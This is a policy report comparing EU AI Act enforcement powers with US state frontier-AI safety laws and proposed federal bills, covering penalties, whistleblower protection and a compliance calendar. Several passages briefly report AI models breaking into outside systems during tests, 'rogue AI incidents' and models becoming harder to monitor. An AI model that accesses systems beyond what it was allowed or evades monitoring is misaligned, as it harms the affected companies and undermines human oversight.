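| Main addition to current state law | Penalties of up to $1 million a day, and a statutory basis for CAISI | A duty of care and a federal power to block releases |
| State laws | Preempts laws on developing models for three years | Overrides state AI laws |

A duty of care would change more than another documentation rule, because companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Someone could then argue that a developer's safety framework was inadequate even if the developer had followed it. Such a duty would work more like Article 55 of the AI Act.

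The Senate bill would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge these decisions in federal court. Neither the state laws nor the June order includes such a power, and the negotiators had not settled how far the bill's power would extend.

Under the House draft, the maximum penalty for a violation lasting 30 days would be $30 million, equal to 6% of annual revenue for a developer just above the threshold. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also write CAISI into law and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director. At present, an administration could close CAISI or change its purpose without asking Congress to repeal a law.

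The House draft's preemption clause would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models but not laws on their use or deployment. It is unclear how this would apply to the three state frontier laws, which cover both development and deployment. Their rules on securing unreleased weights concern development, while the transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model. Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the three laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, but Roll Call found no distinction in the bill between federalising a law and preempting it. DLA Piper concludes only that the clause "could" preempt the three laws.

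The draft limits preemption to three years, so if Congress passed it and preemption began on 1 March 2027, preemption would end on 1 March 2030. Preemption does not ordinarily repeal state laws, so California could probably enforce SB 53 again afterwards unless Congress extended the period. A developer would then have built a system for complying with the federal law and might still need its system for complying with the state law.

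Trahan is also a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House proposal, which would place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. She told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" rather than in the national security apparatus. A separate bipartisan House bill, introduced after the Hugging Face breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This goes beyond the "kill switch" in SB 1047, which mainly required developers to be able to shut down their own models.

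Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

### One national standard or several state laws?

Developers sell the same model throughout the country, so a single federal rule could save them from preparing similar documents for several states. CSIS argues that the states have tested AI laws and that the modest ones that survived could be the basis for a federal law. The federal government also has expertise that no state can match, especially on nuclear weapons and foreign intelligence services. A state emergency agency that receives a worrying report about a model's hacking ability has no equivalent of the NSA to examine it.

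The cost argument is weaker for frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. The three statutes are very similar and mainly affect large companies, whose legal departments can handle the remaining differences, such as incident-reporting deadlines, by following the stricter rule. A fourth or fifth state could still pass an incompatible law, which a national law would prevent.

Opponents of preemption worry that Congress will set a low standard and then do nothing more. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the House draft takes the current floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling". States adopted frontier laws in 2025 and 2026 while Congress adopted none. Under the draft, states could not respond to a new danger in model development for three years, though a model's hacking ability can go from a curiosity to a national security concern within one year.

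The drafters answer that the bill replaces state duties with federal ones, which state attorneys general would enforce. That is reasonable for the state duties the bill copies, but not for those it leaves out. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would preempt California's separate law requiring developers to publish training-data summaries, the nearest American equivalent of the EU's training-content summary. Steinhauser says a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

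The legal research group LawAI calls the House draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but says Congress should not pass it as it stands. It would support a similar bill that preempted fewer state laws and gave the federal government somewhat stronger powers. Congress could also set federal duties as a minimum and let states add to them, which would protect existing state laws but do much less to reduce the number of rules a developer has to follow.

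## How are the duties enforced, and what has been done so far?

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models itself and can fine a provider without going to court. In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general has to sue the developer. Neither method had produced a penalty by early December 2026. The Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and no enforcement case under it had become public.

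### The Commission's powers, from mildest to strongest

| Step | What the Commission can do | What a provider risks by not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Discuss the provider's practices and ask for improvements | Formal action |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Ask for documents and answers | A fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access to it | A fine |
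| Measures (Article 93) | Make the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Forced payment |

The AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025. The Commission calls them its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and says it may use its formal powers when a dialogue isn't enough. A company can fix a problem this way within weeks, without a finding against it. But because the dialogues are private, outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

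The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office can open before using a formal power. A provider facing an order under Article 93 can use this dialogue to offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

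### Simple requests and binding decisions

*Article 91* allows the European Commission to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

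According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission titled its first letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, where the same term is used, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission then repeats its questions in a formal decision, the company must answer, but it can challenge the decision in court.

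Under the AI Act, the Commission can similarly send a second request if a company doesn't reply, and the company then risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Article 91 does not distinguish between the two kinds of request. It says the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, without saying which kind. A provider that ignored a simple request would therefore be relying more on the Commission's usual practice than on the wording of the Act.

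A careless answer to the Commission may be riskier than a late one. If the Commission asks how many people can read a model's weights and the company answers 40 when its records show 400, the company could be fined for the answer even if its security was adequate. In its WSGR Data Advisor, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to decide in advance who will handle requests and who will check the answers.

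### Access to the model

The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after the scientific panel issues a qualified alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure. To require access, the Commission must issue a decision specifying the technical means, conditions and deadline.

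That access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and it can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests.

Independent experts may do the testing on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider, among other things, any contracts the expert has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent. The Commission may have few experts to choose from, because qualified evaluators are scarce and many work for providers.

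### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures from a provider. These requests are in practice orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The mildest measure is to make the provider meet its obligations. The Commission can also require safeguards against a systemic risk or, in extreme cases, have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

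Withdrawal would work well for a model that customers use online, since the provider can switch off access in the EU. It would be much less effective for a model with downloadable weights, because the provider could remove the files from its website but could not retrieve copies that other people had already made.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage. It can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. This is the closest thing in the EU rules to a power to stop a release. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these orders. A provider would probably challenge such an order, because Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures.

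### Fines and the right to a defence

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for obstructing requests and evaluations (1% of turnover or €7.5 million), but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds.

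Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million for providers with a turnover below €500 million, and 3% of turnover for those above it. A start-up with €20 million in sales could therefore in theory be fined 75% of its turnover, though in practice the fine would have to be proportionate. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Signing the Code could therefore reduce a fine, but Article 101 does not specify by how much.

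A provider has several chances to defend itself:

1. The Commission opens proceedings and later sends its preliminary findings.
2. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can ask for the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed.
3. Outside lawyers and experts whom the provider has hired can normally see the unredacted file, but may not share it with their client.
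4. The Commission either closes the case or imposes a fine.
5. The provider can go to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

*Article 94* adds the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against its product, unless the matter is too urgent.

The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. A request for information restarts the period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. For conduct that ended on 20 July 2026, a request sent in October 2026 would move the deadline from July 2031 to October 2031, and further steps could extend it until July 2036.

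### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission opened three reporting channels when its enforcement powers began on 2 August, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. People who work with providers can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build on general-purpose models can complain about the models' providers through a separate channel.

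The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that they covered:

- cybersecurity and physical protection, including how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access companies give to outside evaluators;
- what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how companies monitor the use of a model after release.

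Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules. Some of them had not published the required summary of training content, and some had not answered earlier informal questions.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. The first companies that had to answer were therefore not necessarily those with the most advanced models.

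The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, after several reports about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility over specific incidents before.

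In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the summer break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

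In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission could open investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

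Google has disclosed a similar case, in which a Gemini model accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The reported preparations do not include Google, and the Commission has not explained why.

### Can the Commission fine anyone for the summer's incidents?

One legal obstacle is that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case would then depend on how the company had prepared for the test rather than on what the models did during it. This would be easier to argue if the company used the same risk assessment for models it was already selling in Europe.

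The other problem is that both companies' incidents happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine under Article 101 began to apply. The duties were already binding, but a provider could argue that the Commission may not fine it for earlier conduct, because EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties.

The Commission would have a stronger case if a failure continued into August, for example if a company had still not fixed inadequate monitoring. It could also avoid the problem by fining a company for a misleading answer to the October or November questions. The November question about what the companies have since changed is therefore useful legally as well as technically.

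### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a later New York Times figure of about 40 people for the AI Office's safety unit. Christoph considers the office significantly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

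METR's review of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks to study one question at one company. If the AI Office spent as long on each of the Code's four compulsory risks at ten providers, it would need 1,120 person-weeks a year (28 × 4 × 10). Thirty-six people working 44 weeks a year provide 1,584, so these evaluations would use about 70% of the unit's time, leaving the rest for other work such as reading model reports and following up incidents. The Commission can hire outside experts for some of the evaluations, and it would not need to study every provider so closely every year.

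The Commission's political allies have also criticized it. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims, for instance about how much compute they use, instead of relying on what companies declare.

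The Commission replies that it is already enforcing the Act. Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and Virkkunen promised that enforcement would continue. The Commission also points to its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, though these appointments add few full-time staff.

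The complaint about staffing is more convincing than the complaint about speed. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first proceedings under that law within months of the main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic around the turn of the year, the timetable will be similar. That may be too slow for AI, since a developer could replace its leading model several times before an investigation ends.

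### Who enforces the state laws

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administers the law or receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with the Attorney General |
| Can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | As in New York |
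| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that omits its transparency report breaks the law but does not appear to face a civil penalty under SB 53.

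The state laws are unclear about how to count violations. If a company promises to test four models for biological risk and tests none of them, a prosecutor could argue that it committed four violations, while the company would argue that it committed only one. In California, the difference in penalties is up to $3 million.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) also lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. That would come to $365,000 after a year, which a large developer could easily afford. Developers have a much stronger reason to file because they may not operate a frontier model without a current statement.

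None of the three laws appears to let members of the public sue a developer that breaks its safety duties. Someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and might use a broken safety promise as evidence. But if the attorney general decides not to act on a violation that has not yet harmed anyone, no one else can easily take it to court.

State officials also have weaker investigative powers than the Commission. An attorney general can demand documents under general state law, but SB 53 gives officials no power to test a model, which the Commission can do. An official who suspects that a company misreported an evaluation would have to prove it mainly from the company's own records and staff.

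### The first allegation under SB 53

The best-known allegation came in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, the group said OpenAI released it without the safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not necessary in this case.

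The dispute is therefore about what OpenAI's own framework means. The Midas Project argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He said this made a violation embarrassing.

A court might be less strict. If a sentence in a framework has two reasonable readings, the developer can argue that it followed one of them in good faith.

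The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not say whether it would investigate. No public outcome had followed by early December, but investigations of this kind can remain confidential for a long time, so this does not show that the office rejected the allegation.

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report with anonymised and combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The public may learn a little more from these reports about how the law is working.

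### How the laws protect whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company has broken a promise in its framework. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but a salesperson who hears that the company skipped a test probably does not and would have to rely on general employment law.

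California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must give whoever made a report monthly updates and, at least every quarter, share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for a court order to stop it and recover reasonable legal fees, and this protection is the only part of SB 53 that a private person can clearly enforce.

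New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent section, although the state's general whistleblower law may protect some of the same people.

The EU's whistleblower tool accepts reports from a wider group, including anyone who works with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Act also applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation. But most leading developers have their safety staff in the United States, and member states may have little power to stop an American employer from dismissing an employee there. SB 53 would not necessarily protect that employee either, because it covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to the AI Office.

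### Comparing the maximum penalties

The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the company would need 600 violations there to face the same total, treating a dollar and a euro as equal. In New York or Illinois, where the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, it would need 201.

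Turnover gives another sense of scale. The company takes in €600 million in about 11 days and €1 million in about 26 minutes.

The gap between the maximum EU and California fines is much smaller for a company near California's revenue threshold. If a company has a turnover of €500 million, the maximum EU fine is €15 million, roughly the maximum penalty for 15 violations in California.

The maximum penalties overstate the difference between EU and state penalties in practice. The Commission has never imposed a fine under Article 101, and its first could be far below the limit. The state maximums are small enough that a court could plausibly impose them in full. Even so, a large developer would probably lose more money by delaying a release for a week to finish its tests than by paying California's maximum fine for a single violation, so the fine alone gives it little reason to wait.

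### What deters companies besides fines

Losing access to the European market could cost much more than a fine. Suppose the company with €20 billion in turnover earns a quarter of it in the EU. If the Commission kept its models off the market for six months, the company would lose about €2.5 billion in sales, more than four times the maximum fine.

The threat to restrict or withdraw models is only as strong as the Commission's willingness to carry it out. Doing so would also cut off businesses across Europe that have built products on those models. The Commission would therefore find it easier to restrict one new model, while customers kept using the previous version, than to withdraw a company's whole range.

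The states have no comparable power over a dangerous model, since a developer can satisfy the disclosure-statement rule in New York and Illinois just by filing the statement.

Publicity can affect a company before any regulator reaches a decision. News of a formal investigation may worry customers and investors, and a listed company may have to disclose the investigation. If a public safety statement turns out to be false, shareholders might sue over the resulting fall in the share price, even though the state AI laws themselves give them no right to sue. Companies face more of this pressure over the frameworks they publish in California than over their confidential reports to the AI Office.

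Private companies have no right to enforce these duties under the statutes, but they can get one by contract. A bank that builds a product on a general-purpose model could require the developer to promise to comply with the AI Act and SB 53 and to give notice of any investigation. If the developer broke that promise, the bank could end the contract or claim damages without waiting for an official to act. A large customer can negotiate such terms, but a small business usually has to accept the developer's standard ones.

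California's Attorney General obtained concessions from OpenAI two months before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so the Attorney General had a say in whether it could restructure. MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) reports that the office agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI promised, among other things, to prioritise safety and remain in California. The office could not use this method against a developer that had always been a for-profit company.

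## Can one compliance programme satisfy both regimes?

A developer can do most of the expensive work once by following the stricter rule on each point. One set of tests, one security programme and one safety framework can then serve the EU and all three states. The developer must still prepare separate filings, because neither the EU nor any of the states currently accepts a document filed under another regime in place of its own.

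### A release in March 2027

Suppose an American firm with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and launches it in the EU and the US on 2 March 2027. The firm has signed the Code of Practice, sells in Europe through an Irish subsidiary and does not release its weights. It has never trained a model this large. The training compute is 30 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and three times the state threshold, so the firm has the full set of duties under both regimes.

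The first deadline falls before training begins. When the firm approves the training plan on 1 September 2026, it knows that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 15 September. If training starts on 1 October and runs at a steady rate for 90 days, the model passes the threshold after three days, because its total training compute is 30 times the threshold. A firm that waited until then to notify the Commission would be more than two weeks late.

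| Date | What the firm does | Where the work counts |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 September 2026 | Notifies the Commission | EU |
| By 1 October 2026 | Publishes its safety framework as training starts | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028; the EU, if it needs a public summary |
| By 8 October 2026 | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | EU |
| 2–27 November 2026 | Holds a public call for outside evaluators | EU; the state transparency report also covers their involvement |
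| By 1 January 2027 | Files disclosure statements | New York and Illinois, separately |
| 4–29 January 2027 | Runs the full tests, with outside evaluators | EU; much of the work also counts in all three states |
| 31 January–2 March 2027 | Gives the federal government access, if the model qualifies and the firm agrees | Voluntary federal framework |
| By 2 March 2027 | Completes the technical documentation and the information for builders, and publishes the training-content summary | EU |
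| By 2 March 2027 | Gives the AI Office the model report | EU |
| By 2 March 2027 | Publishes the transparency report | All three states |
| By 31 March 2027 | Sends its first summary of internal-use risks | All three states, through three offices |
| By 2 September 2027 | Updates the model report, unless an exception applies | EU |
| By 1 October 2027 | Reviews the framework | EU, California and New York |
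| From 1 January 2028 | Has an independent auditor check its compliance every year | Illinois |

Work that serves both regimes is due by the earlier deadline. The Code would give the firm until 13 October, four weeks after the notice, to approve its framework. But SB 53 covers a developer that has begun to train a frontier model, so on the most natural reading the firm needs a published framework when training starts.

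The New York disclosure statement can also be due well before launch. A large developer must file it before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If its engineers in New York are working on the model, it needs the statement on 1 January, when the law takes effect. The developer must also pay a share of the state's costs of administering the disclosure duty.

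The firm finishes its tests before the federal review because the review's reported terms limit employees' access to the model. If the January tests show an unacceptable risk, the firm must add safeguards and test again, which would probably delay the launch.

The January tests are the most valuable work that counts towards both regimes. A company that tests to the Code's standard has better evidence than any state requires, and can summarise the same results in its transparency report. Morrison Foerster considers the reports required by California and New York identical. The company can publish one version for all three states if it makes the risk summaries machine-readable for Illinois.

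California's part of the calendar could still change. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom issued the order in September amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, and that it revives parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024.

### What has to stay separate

Only the EU specifies harmful manipulation as a risk, so the firm must write scenarios, tests and risk tiers for it that no US state requires. If the firm includes these in the framework it publishes in California, the state's Attorney General could argue that it must comply with them there too. Its lawyers may therefore prefer to include them only in the version for the AI Office.

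The model report and the transparency report must also stay separate, because the model report contains material the firm would not want to publish, such as its development plans. The firm can write both from the same file of evidence, but it must keep them consistent. If the public report describes a risk as low and the confidential one describes it as close to the limit, the firm has given officials good evidence of a misleading statement.

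A single incident could require reports to five offices: the AI Office, one office each in California and New York, and two in Illinois. Meeting the shortest deadline would not be enough to comply with every regime, because the definitions of a reportable incident differ, most clearly on stolen weights. The forms also differ. Goodwin notes that a Californian report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, and New York has the same requirement.

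The outside evaluators who test the model for the EU cannot replace the Illinois auditor, who checks the firm's compliance. The firm could ask that auditor to check its Californian promises during the same visit, but this may become harder in 2029. California passed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state registry may assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that they could add to regulatory fragmentation.

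### How OpenAI and Anthropic combine the rules

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). The document serves as OpenAI's required framework in California and as the public summary of its EU safety framework. The May version does not mention New York or Illinois, where the governor had not yet signed SB 315. The Illinois column below therefore compares OpenAI's text with the law and does not reflect any claim by the company.

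| Part of OpenAI's framework | California | EU Code | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document itself | The required public framework | Summary of a separate framework | Covers many of the topics required from 2028 |
| Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Systemic risk tiers | As in California |
| Harmful manipulation | Not required | Required, but OpenAI has no finished tiers | Not required |
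| Reports on each model | Public transparency report | Model report, with a check every six months on whether to update it | Public report with machine-readable summaries |
| Outside experts | OpenAI must describe its approach | Normally required for model tests | As in California, plus the audit from 2028 |
| Company responsible | OpenAI OpCo LLC | OpenAI Ireland Limited | None named |

OpenAI uses the term "systemic" risk to cover both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks. Its definition includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. California also counts serious injuries towards the 50. OpenAI's definition does not mention serious injuries, though its list of examples is open-ended.

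For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI sets a stricter comparison than state law requires. Its second tier covers a model that gives novices meaningful help compared with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. State law excludes help that people can already find elsewhere, so the legal test can become easier to pass as public information improves.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is weaker. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release may be better than testing beforehand, which is reasonable for influence campaigns that depend on how people use a model. But the Code requires tiers and an estimate for manipulation too. Unless the AI Office has a fuller version, OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code here.

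OpenAI is also vague about outside evaluation, which the Code normally requires. It writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The full framework could contain a firmer promise, but "may" is safer for the company in a public document that California can enforce.

Anthropic likewise separates its legal framework from its voluntary policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go beyond the law or differ from it, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*. Anthropic announced the compliance framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework as a second document.

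This arrangement lets a company set ambitious internal goals without making each one enforceable under SB 53, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which promises are binding. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. In September, it also accused the company of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

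### When one rule can stand in for another

All three state laws let a developer meet some duties by complying with a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. Under California's SB 53, this rule can be a law, regulation or guidance document intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and it need not require any report to California. A developer that declares to the Office of Emergency Services that it will follow the federal rule counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets that rule.

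Under New York's similar clause, an office in the Department of Financial Services can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

The Illinois clause can cover more duties but is harder to use. The federal rules must match or exceed the state's requirements on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the Californian and New York model does not include the audit condition. Wilson Sonsini add that a developer violates the Illinois Act if it relies on a designated federal standard and fails to meet it.

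If Congress required developers to report incidents to CAISI within 72 hours, under a definition at least as broad as the states', California and New York could designate the federal law. The invented firm could then make one report instead of two. It would still have to report separately in Illinois unless Congress also required risk mitigation and audits at least as strict as that state's.

The clauses have little practical use in December 2026 because no federal law requires comparable incident reports. None of them covers EU law, so a report to the AI Office does not satisfy a state duty. A separate Illinois bill shows how a state could recognise EU rules. It would treat a developer as meeting one of its requirements if the developer had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

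A provider that has not signed the Code could submit the work it did to comply with California law as evidence that it complies with Article 55, but the Commission would decide whether that work was enough.

### The Paris Call

Mutual recognition would go further, with each government accepting compliance with the other's rules as compliance with its own. The EU and the US have no such agreement for frontier models.

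The broadest recent step towards common rules is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository. They also recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way.

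Common formats would let the invented firm describe a test once and reuse the description. But the declaration commits no regulator to accept another's documents, and it sets no deadlines. It goes beyond the three state laws in one respect, because developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) initially listed six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and invited further endorsements. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, without explanation, leaving nine companies.

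According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed, but the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for systemic-risk models, is not on either list. The two authorities most important to any EU-US agreement are therefore missing. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

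### Lower costs or weaker rules?

Mutual recognition would mainly spare the hypothetical firm filings and legal review. It would save less than the firm's long compliance calendar suggests, because the most expensive work is testing, outside evaluation and security, and the firm can already use much of that work in several places. A firm just above $500 million in revenue would benefit more, since it must make the same filings and probably has fewer lawyers.

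If the EU accepted a Californian transparency report in place of a model report, the AI Office would no longer receive the full test results or the detailed case for release. If California accepted the confidential model report instead, the public could lose the only account of the tests it is entitled to read. The Illinois clause reduces this risk by requiring equivalent or stricter federal rules, but developers may wait years for Congress to pass such rules.

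Incident reporting is the best candidate for a common rule. A single form with the shortest existing deadline would save developers time during an emergency and give every authority the same facts. The definition of an incident would have to include stolen weights, as the Code's does. If negotiators adopted the state definition to reach agreement sooner, the EU would lose its earliest warning of a theft.

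Common tests would make results easier to compare, but regulators would be less likely to catch each other's mistakes. If every regulator relied on the same biological weapons test and it had a flaw, all of them would misjudge the same models.

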